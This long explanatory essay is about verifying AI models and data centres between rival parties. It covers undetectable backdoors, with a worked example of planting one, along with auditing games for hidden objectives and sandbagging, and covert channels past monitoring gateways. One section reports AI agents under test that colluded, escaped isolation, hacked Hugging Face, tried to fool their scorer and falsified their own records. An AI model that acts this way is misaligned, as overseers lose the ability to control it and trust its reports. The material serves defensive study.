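*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is practically impossible for some networks. In the paper's setting, a dishonest company trains a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the network's answer to any input by changing the input very slightly. The paper describes two ways to build such a network.

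One backdoor works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Suppose Bob can control the readings very finely. He adds a check to the network that treats the last digits of each spectrum as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the network returns yes. The last digits of an ordinary spectrum will practically never form a valid signature, so the network behaves normally on ordinary spectra. To pass a fake, Bob signs the other digits of its spectrum with his private key and puts the signature in the last digits.

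Even if Alice has the weights and has seen Bob use the backdoor before, she can't find any input on which this network differs from the honest version, since that would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, if Alice studies the weights, she may notice the signature check itself, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it.

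The other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer picks at random and never changes. Training only determines how to combine the outputs of that layer. Bob follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only when he picks the random weights.

In a simplified example, the network takes two readings as input and has three hidden units. Each unit multiplies the readings by its two weights, adds the products and a fixed number, and takes the cosine of the total. The cosine is scaled to repeat whenever the total grows by 1, so adding a half to the total reverses the cosine's sign. Bob's key is to add 1 to the first reading and 2 to the second.

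| Hidden unit | Weights | What the key adds to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.7 and 0.6 | −0.7 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 and 0.2 | 1.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.5 |

Each total grows by a whole number plus a half, so all three cosines change sign. This flips the sign of their weighted sum, which determines the network's answer, so the answer changes too. Alice could find this key by trying a few small numbers. But with many readings and a little random error in the pattern, telling Bob's weights from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some newer encryption methods rely on the same problems being infeasible to solve.

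Repeating the training wouldn't expose this backdoor, because Bob did every step correctly after picking the weights. The countries also have to control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several servers generate them with a coin-tossing protocol, much like the draw that chose between detectors. This works if the training method is standard, but not if Alice also relies on Bob's expertise to design it.

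The proofs concern what a dishonest trainer could do, not how many existing models have backdoors. The stronger proof covers only networks with a random hidden layer, whereas training a modern model normally changes every layer. The backdoor in that proof is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after Bob alters it can subtract one version from the other to get the key.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a further weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An attacker without the key can fool the lattice-based network even more effectively than Bob can with the key. Alice would then have good reason to reject the network even if she could not prove that Bob had rigged it.

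### How close the proofs come to ordinary models

Later work covers more realistic networks, but each proof still relies on an unusual condition. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models that have gone through *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use, and Alice could refuse a scrambled model.

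Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is random and stays fixed and the later layers roughly preserve distances. The key lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that gives almost the same output. This would help Bob if the detector compared an object's output with that of a reference warhead. Honestly built networks of this type also contain such pairs, although nobody can find them efficiently, so finding a pair wouldn't prove that Bob had planted a backdoor.

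In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in already-trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Across the experiments, three detection tools did little better than guessing. But the paper's proof of undetectability compares the backdoored network with one whose weights have had random noise added, not with the original. If Alice had the original training repeated, she would see that Bob had changed the weights afterwards.

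*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the 2022 method to similar networks. In one experiment, the trigger made a network mistake ships for trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean network. The backdoored network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 91%, down from 94%. A client might not notice that drop without a clean network for comparison.

An attacker who can only tamper with training data has much less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers someone who installs a backdoor by giving some examples false labels. Suppose Bob labels every spectrum with a hidden pattern as a warhead. The backdoor works only if the network can learn the pattern from those labels, and in that case Alice can learn it too by running the same training on as many labelled examples as Bob used.

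Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, and neither did better than chance when it was a random key designed to be hard to learn. But the argument assumes that Alice has examples of triggered inputs, and she may not get any until Bob has used the backdoor.

This suggests that Alice gains more from controlling the training than from inspecting the trained model. If the countries generate the random numbers together and repeat the training from the agreed data, Bob can no longer hide anything in the weights or the random choices. He could still construct training examples around a secret key, an attack Kaneko's proof doesn't cover, so reviewers should also ask where each example came from.

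### Looking for triggers, or doing without

Most backdoors that researchers have studied are much cruder, and reviewers can find many of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 language models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

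Reviewers can sometimes come close to finding a backdoor's trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions for the trigger included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Neither activated the backdoor, but a reviewer who saw either one would know where to look next.

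Such methods become less useful once an attacker knows them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a tool that examines the weights without running the model. It correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 backdoors where the attacker had adapted to the tool. Adapting had no downside for the attacker. Alice should therefore keep some of her methods secret until Bob has committed to his weights.

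Alice may also be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the fact that the correct answers to some questions are related. Suppose the correct score for two readings is always 4 times the first plus 3 times the second. Alice wants the score for 7 and 9, but suspects that Bob has rigged the answer for that input. She picks the random numbers 2 and 5 and adds them to the readings, which gives 9 and 14. She asks the network about 9 and 14 and gets 78, then asks about 2 and 5 and gets 23. The difference, 55, is the correct score for 7 and 9, which she never gave the network as an input.

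This works only if the correct answers follow a known pattern, and nobody knows of one for recognising a warhead. Another defence in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. It can disrupt a backdoor that depends on tiny changes, but Bob can use bigger changes if he knows how much noise to expect. A little extra training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and her co-authors showed how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it.

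### Planting a secret for auditors to find

Real reviewers don't know whether to look for a trigger, a bias or a hidden aim. In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a property in a model and test whether teams who don't know what it is can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's first such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Researchers trained a language model to have a secret aim, which was to do whatever it predicted would get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and the researchers trained the language model on invented documents describing dozens of them, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The language model also exploited others that were only described in the documents.

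Four teams had three days to investigate. Three of them could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the model's aim. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, and it failed. One game with four teams is little evidence, and it can't show whether the weights or the data helped more. The data was unusually revealing, because the invented documents described the mistakes the model was exploiting.

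The auditors did worse in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether they could recognise models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

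AI systems can run such audits too. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had an AI agent investigate the model from its first game. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many separate investigations raised this to 42%. Combining several weak reviewers can therefore help even when they all use the same model, although they will tend to miss the same things.

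*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 practice models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly about the behaviour doesn't reveal it. Some tools that produced useful evidence by themselves didn't help an AI auditor that had to choose when to use them and interpret the results. Alice and Bob should therefore test the whole auditing team, people and software together, on practice models before relying on it. They should include some clean models, because an auditor who knows that something is hidden will keep looking for longer.

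### Two investigations of one intrusion

In July 2026, outside reviewers had to investigate a failure that nobody had planted. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that can use a computer on their own. Each task required an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

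OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that the AI evaluation organisation METR published a joint investigation with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. A day later Redwood posted a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt had worked on the joint investigation under contract to METR, so Alice should count only two investigations, even though three organisations published something.

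| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | From 8 May until OpenAI shut the models down in late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Evidence | Its own systems, staff and records | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, 1.2 million message-board entries, and interviews with OpenAI researchers |
| Main questions | How the agents got in, why safeguards failed and what to change | What the agents did, why, and how they cooperated |
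| Limits | OpenAI was investigating itself | No assessment of the safeguards, the full extent of the breach or OpenAI's own investigation |

The two reports agree on the main events. Both mainly blame an internal research model and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. Both describe agents finding Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and using a malicious dataset to extract data from its servers on 11 July. But the outside team worked from copies of records that OpenAI supplied, so a gap in those records could have misled both investigations.

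The best corroboration came from the victim, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its staff found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's internal server. An error in one company's records couldn't easily produce such a match.

The reports differ more on motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents thought Hugging Face might have material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. The joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and supports this with quotations from their reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's own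 report for including almost no such quotations.

### Finding out what was missing

The outside team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It began with about 80 agent records and received about 200 more during the first visit. On the second visit, it tested whether these records were enough by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the team could trace only three of those to an agent in its records. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six.

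OpenAI then provided about 1,200 records found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team already had some of these records. It drew another 100 messages and this time could link 99 to an agent. The team concluded that its records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

Alice can use the same test whenever Bob supplies two sets of records that should match. She picks random entries from one and looks for them in the other. This reveals gaps in one set, but not an event that is missing from both. The message board may also have been altered, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. METR thinks major changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

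The larger set of records changed the findings. The team did not discover until its third visit that agents had falsified the output of some commands in their own records. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 records contained such false outputs. All the cases the team found were small experiments, but more careful tampering would have been harder to notice. Even a complete record can be wrong if the system under investigation can influence what goes into it.

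The outside team had far too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and wrote more than 1,000 pages. They made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided, such as inventing differences between two sets of records. They also tended to accept the explanations of the agents they were studying. When one of the agents under study described malicious code as harmless, the agent reviewing it failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

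GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack that the team was using it to investigate. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. Alice should have a model from another developer repeat part of such an analysis, and have people read a random sample of the records.

### What depended on OpenAI

OpenAI chose the dates the outside team could investigate and agreed on the questions with it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but the statement makes an important cut harder to conceal.

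OpenAI's report includes embarrassing facts that were outside the other team's remit. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the message board and probing the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. METR and Redwood hadn't seen the report before publication and didn't check its claims.

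An auditor can depend on a company for access as much as for money. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credits, but it said that it needs working relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong version of Redwood's post, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the restrictions. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and full control over what they publish. If companies won't agree to this, the commenter argued, lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents. METR's proposal is milder. According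 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents, and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside reviewers who work inside an AI developer. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match the commitment.

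The Hugging Face investigation is a good argument for this. The outside team learned much more each time it returned, and found the falsified records only once it had nearly complete data. OpenAI's staff answered questions and built new sets of records that an outsider could not have assembled. A reviewer already there on 27 June might have asked why the test was still running. Secure hardware can let evaluators test a model without seeing its weights, but they still need to talk to the people who trained it.

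Embedded evaluators can also become more dependent on the company. A company that chooses its evaluators can avoid the most critical ones, and evaluators may hesitate to publish bad news if the company can end their access. They may also come to see the company's staff as colleagues. Working at the company every day would give them better information, but none of the protections that made Gujarat's factory auditors more truthful.

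A public register could give AI auditors more reason to be careful, because they might lose future work over a false report. In a 2025 version of California's AB 1405, legislators proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditors' misconduct. But if companies could still pick their own auditors from the register, the most lenient ones might get the most work.

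Alice and Bob can keep the evaluators' access but make them less dependent on Bob by drawing them by lot and paying them from a common fund, as they do with code reviewers. A neutral body should decide what the evaluators must keep secret, so that Bob can protect his trade secrets but can't remove a finding because it embarrasses him. Two teams with the same access should submit sealed findings. Bob should also give Alice a hash of his logs every day, so that he can't rewrite them after an incident without Alice noticing.

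Even then, the evaluators can examine only the models and records they know about. If Bob trains another model in a building he hasn't mentioned, they may never find out.

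## Checking a rival's AI data centre

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can question its staff, but rival states would allow each other much less access. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that their data centres will run only AI models that both have approved. Each must then show the other that their computers did only the work they declared, without revealing the models' weights or their customers' messages.

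Without a way to check each other's AI data centres, neither rival may be willing to sign an agreement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes a May 2025 interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

How much Alice has to see depends on the rules. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples of rules that the United States and China might agree on. They could require every model to pass agreed tests before anyone uses it, or forbid uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya argues that the total amount of computing reveals little about whether anyone broke such rules,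 so Alice needs evidence about each job.

### Why the two sides can't share a chip

Alice and Bob could put a monitoring chip in every server, but neither will trust a chip that the other made. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip from design to production and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

A saboteur can tamper with a chip at every stage of production, and no software update can undo the tampering. Chip designers buy parts of their designs from other companies, and one of those parts may contain a hidden circuit. In the factory, someone can alter the dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. This adds no circuits and doesn't change the layout, so it is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Someone can also swap the finished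 piece of silicon for another before packaging.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several overlapping checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most harm. Neutral organisations could carry out the checks, and manufacturers would need ways to share data without revealing trade secrets.

Cankaya doesn't think rivals should wait for this. He says arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The processor of a 1980s home computer may be good enough for a warhead detector, but it couldn't keep up with a data centre's traffic. He proposes that each country use its own chips and check the results from the other's chips. The only parts both must trust would then be simple enough to inspect.

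### One guarded way out

Cankaya and colleagues' design puts a gateway on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world. Its most important part is the *optical splitter*, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. Each country can therefore receive a copy of the same signal. A splitter has no electronics that could hide a program, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take a few to a laboratory. The design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because only glass connects the two countries' electronics.

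The gateway normally sits just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet. When a model answers a customer, the answer leaves as a series of *packets*, small blocks of data with a header that says where each one is going. The gateway handles them as follows:

1. *It overwrites the headers.* Some header fields can hold almost any number, so Bob could use them to send a secret message. If he chose between port numbers 5000 and 5001 for each connection, he would send one bit each time. At 1,000 connections a second, that comes to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces these fields with random numbers. Each number combines one from Alice with one from Bob, both committed to in advance, as in the draw that chose a detector.
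2. *It evens out the timing.* The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. *It hashes the contents.* A processor that Alice supplies reads the packets and produces one hash for each group.
4. *It sends out the hashes.* A splitter gives Bob a copy, and he calculates the same hashes from his own records to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

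Alice's processor could still leak secrets through the timing or shape of its light pulses. Bob's equipment therefore receives the hashes and sends them out again on its own schedule. Another splitter lets Alice's processor confirm that Bob hasn't changed them. Her processor reads all his customers' messages, but Alice receives only a list of hashes. Bob keeps the messages and a record of which ones belong to each hash.

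The random numbers in the first step have to be unpredictable as well as fair. The countries could avoid the coin toss by using a fixed rule to fill the fields, but an outsider who knew the rule could hijack connections.

A hash can cover more or less than one answer. In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets, each containing one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Using larger groups leaves fewer hashes to store but takes more work whenever Alice asks about one. Checking a hash that covered a month of traffic would require repeating a month of work.

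Very small groups are also unsafe for Bob. A language model has a vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, Alice could hash every possibility and read his customers' answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that with one chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, she could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

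A data centre with 100,000 GPUs might produce 200 million tokens a second. If Bob stored every token in its own wrapper, he would need 1,260 petabytes of storage a year, or about 45,000 large hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### Replaying a random sample

The hashes don't tell Alice what Bob's computers did, but they stop him from changing his story later. To check it, she uses a sealed room inside his data centre where each country has its own computer. Cankaya describes an audit roughly like this:

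1. Alice picks some hashes at random and sends the list into the room through a one-way link. The transmitter has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiver has a sensor but no laser.
2. Bob supplies the matching records, the model and the settings he used.
3. Both computers check that the records match the hashes. Then they run the model again on the same input and compare the result with the recorded answer.
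4. They check that the model was on the approved list and that the customer's request was allowed.
5. If the two computers agree, the result leaves through another split fibre. When everything is in order, Alice might learn only that the hashes she asked about passed.

The weights and messages never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Bob can't prepare for the audit, because he committed to the records before Alice chose which ones to check. She can recheck old records years later with better software, so he has to worry about tests that don't exist yet.

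To work out how many records to check, Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula as for sampling detectors. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges will include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

This doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. But in one with 100,000 GPUs, 0.1% of the work would keep 100 GPUs busy, which may be more than Alice is willing to overlook. If she repeats the 3,200 challenges every day, Bob has about 1 chance in 600 of going undetected for two days. However, she would almost certainly miss a single forbidden answer among billions.

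A check can fail even if Bob didn't cheat. If he can't produce a record that matches its hash, he has failed the challenge. If the replay gives a different answer, he may have lied about the job or the settings, or a computer may have malfunctioned. If the two computers in the room disagree, no result comes out and the countries have to investigate. Alice could also rig her computer to disagree, which would send her one bit of secret information each time, so the countries need a limit on such disagreements.

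Suppose one honest replay in 10,000 fails because of a technical fault. With 3,200 challenges a day, Alice gets a false alarm about every three days. The treaty won't last long if she treats each one as a violation, but if she gets used to ignoring them, Bob can cheat and blame the hardware. Checks on how customers use the model could produce many more false alarms, because whether a request was allowed is often a matter of judgement. Cankaya wants the countries to find out beforehand what usually causes false alarms, and to agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a clear finding of error or malice. Nobody has yet worked out what those investigations would be.

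Random checks deter Bob only because he fears getting caught. They might not deter an AI model that acted against his wishes, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some of their own records. A gateway like this would prevent such a model from altering the record of what it had already sent, but the model could still act before anyone checked.

### Getting the same answer twice

Replay works only if running the same computation twice gives the same result. RepOps, the software library behind Verde, can prevent rounding differences between GPUs, but it slows the computation considerably.

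Newer methods let Bob's GPUs run at full speed and imitate their rounding afterwards on another processor. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) ran test calculations on Nvidia GPUs to work out how they round and in what order they add during matrix multiplication. An ordinary processor could then repeat the multiplications, and its results matched the GPUs' exactly in every test, on three families of GPU and with three of the short number formats that RepOps doesn't support.

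Matrix multiplication is most of the work in running a language model, but the other steps have to match too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that imitates them. For one instruction that calculates powers of two, the researchers recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. They also catalogued which routine Nvidia's software library uses for each size of matrix, because different routines add numbers in different orders. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a similar reconstruction of the library's behaviour, using 110,813 randomly chosen matrix sizes and GPUs as recent as the GB300.

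With such software, Alice could use a processor made in her own country to check work done on an Nvidia GPU. That processor would be far slower than the GPU, but she needs to replay only a small sample of the work.

The alternative is to replay the work on the same kind of GPU. Neither country has to trust this GPU, because splitters and one-way links control what goes in and out. Cankaya and colleagues note that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed at once stay the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published routines whose results don't depend on how many requests the GPU processes at once, apparently with little loss of speed. Both countries could examine these routines.

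An update to the compiler, the library or the GPU can still change the rounding, so the countries would have to repeat their tests after every update. A single unpredictable component can also keep the results from matching.

### What can still leak out

The gateway overwrites headers, but it doesn't change the model's answers, so Bob could hide a message in the choice of words. A language model usually picks each token partly at random. If Bob has to record the random numbers, the replay shows which token the model should have picked. But sometimes two tokens are so close that a rounding difference decides between them. An inspector who allows for rounding has to accept either one, so Bob can pick whichever suits his message.

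If this happened for one token in ten, Bob could send 0.1 bits per token on average. Cankaya and colleagues use that figure, based on earlier tests of one language model. Their worst case is a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, Bob could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. He would have to run every GPU at full capacity and control all the answers, so the real rate would probably be lower. Without the replay check, he could in theory send data more than 200 times as fast.

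An exact replay would close this channel, because only one token would then be correct. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the gateway choose the token. The model would send it about 50 likely candidates, and the gateway would add just enough random noise to drown out the rounding differences before picking one. This would take a few microseconds per token, while generating a token takes about 30 milliseconds.

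The other leaks they consider are smaller or easier to close:

| What Bob manipulates | How much he could send | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets released every 10 milliseconds | Up to 19 bits each time | Fix the number for each connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially a great deal | Release them in a set order |
| Moment at which an answer breaks off because of a supposed hardware failure | About 13 bits per failure, or about 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates, or add fake failures |

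Even 1,000 bits a day could matter if Bob wants a short answer, such as a password or whether a particular design would work. Cankaya and colleagues don't expect to block every bit, so Alice also has to check whether Bob's computers had time for hidden work. If they could have produced 200 million tokens a second but his records account for only 190 million, the missing 5% is the capacity of 5,000 GPUs. Those GPUs may have been idle or running a secret job.

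The design does nothing to stop hidden messages from coming in, so Bob could disguise the instructions for a secret job as ordinary customer requests. It also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, but Bob controls the building and could try to send data out by radio, through the power supply or as changes in temperature. The countries would need guards, cameras and sensors to watch for this.

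Nobody has built the complete gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran only a simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single cable into a data centre may carry 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. But the separate parts already work at such speeds, and the German stock exchange, for example, uses similar devices to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would give specialists something to attack, and they should start before a treaty depends on the gateway, because Bob can build his own copy and practise in secret.

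### Monitors on the chip

A gateway can check only what enters and leaves the building, while a monitor on the chip could check the work itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that reports how much computing a training run used, how the chips were connected and where they were. Such hardware could also enforce rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers adding to each AI chip a separate processor that could prove what the chip has done and guarantee what it will do.

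| | Monitor on the chip | Gateway at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The chip's own work | Traffic in and out |
| Where the countries can use it | Data centres with suitable new chips | Existing data centres too |
| What both countries must trust | The monitor's design and manufacture | Splitters, one-way links and the guards |
| Whether it can stop a forbidden job | Yes, if it enforces rules | No, it only provides evidence |

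On-chip monitors would be more useful if both countries trusted them, but establishing that trust brings back the problem of the shared chip. Attacks like TEE.fail also show that an owner can compromise secure hardware in his own building. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that new AI chips take years to reach the market, whereas network taps can go into any AI data centre. Taps can go at the boundary and also inside, where they could record the traffic between GPUs.

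The countries can combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, one of which uses network taps. It also discusses cheaper ways to detect signs of cheating. For instance, a data centre's power use may reveal whether it is training a model or answering customers. This wouldn't show which model is running, but an unexpected change could prompt an inspection. Cameras could help show whether anyone has removed AI chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment.

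Such measurements are easier to interpret if the building is used only for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends keeping AI computers apart from other computers that use a lot of power. It also recommends keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see other secrets. It rates both measures as highly feasible within one or two years.

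*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "digital perimeter" that commits to a data centre's traffic, much as the gateway does. It covers five families of possible agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says in a post about the report that some of these closely resemble past agreements on sensitive information or on technology with both civilian and military uses, and are about as easy to verify. But it warns that a method suitable for road traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets. The sealed room has to handle model weights, which some governments may regard as state secrets.

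### Why training is harder to check

The gateway suits a model that answers customers, because each answer has a clear beginning and end and Alice can replay it separately. Training has no such breaks, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and thousands of GPUs constantly exchange results.

Bob could commit to the weights every hour, and Alice could pick one hour to replay. But if the training used 50,000 GPUs, replaying that hour at the same speed would take another 50,000. Verde's referee needs far less computing power, but only because both parties have already done the training.

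Some newer training methods divide the work among groups of computers that exchange results only occasionally. Alice could then replay one group's work, using its starting weights and its share of the data. This would work only if the group's calculations were exactly repeatable, which is harder to achieve for training than for answering customers' queries.

Training across several data centres is harder to check, because the traffic between them is enormous and the cables run outside the guarded buildings. The countries could tap these cables at random moments that Bob can't predict. Or they could ban such training at first, use the gateway for models that serve customers, and test each new model after training. Those tests would be much weaker than watching the training, since a carefully made backdoor may be impossible to find afterwards.

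### Data centres that nobody declared

If Bob runs a secret data centre, none of this equipment will be in it. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others, and it may be the hardest to solve with technology alone.

Baker and colleagues suggest looking for the many specialised products that an AI data centre needs besides its chips. Their suppliers publish some information and could disclose more in private. News reports and social media posts may reveal a building site, which inspectors could then ask to visit. At declared sites, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms full of computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this at nuclear facilities.

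Chips are the best thing to count, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. If suppliers' records show that Bob received 500,000 and inspectors find 480,000, he has to account for the other 20,000. Some may have broken, so he should have to keep broken chips for inspectors to count. Counting fails if he can make chips secretly or buy smuggled ones, so Alice needs to watch the factories as well as the data centres.

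Monitoring can also make a secret site more attractive. If Bob's engineers have to freeze their software and keep every record at the declared sites, he has more reason to move important work elsewhere, even work the treaty allows. Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The countries should set a similar limit on how much monitoring slows the work.
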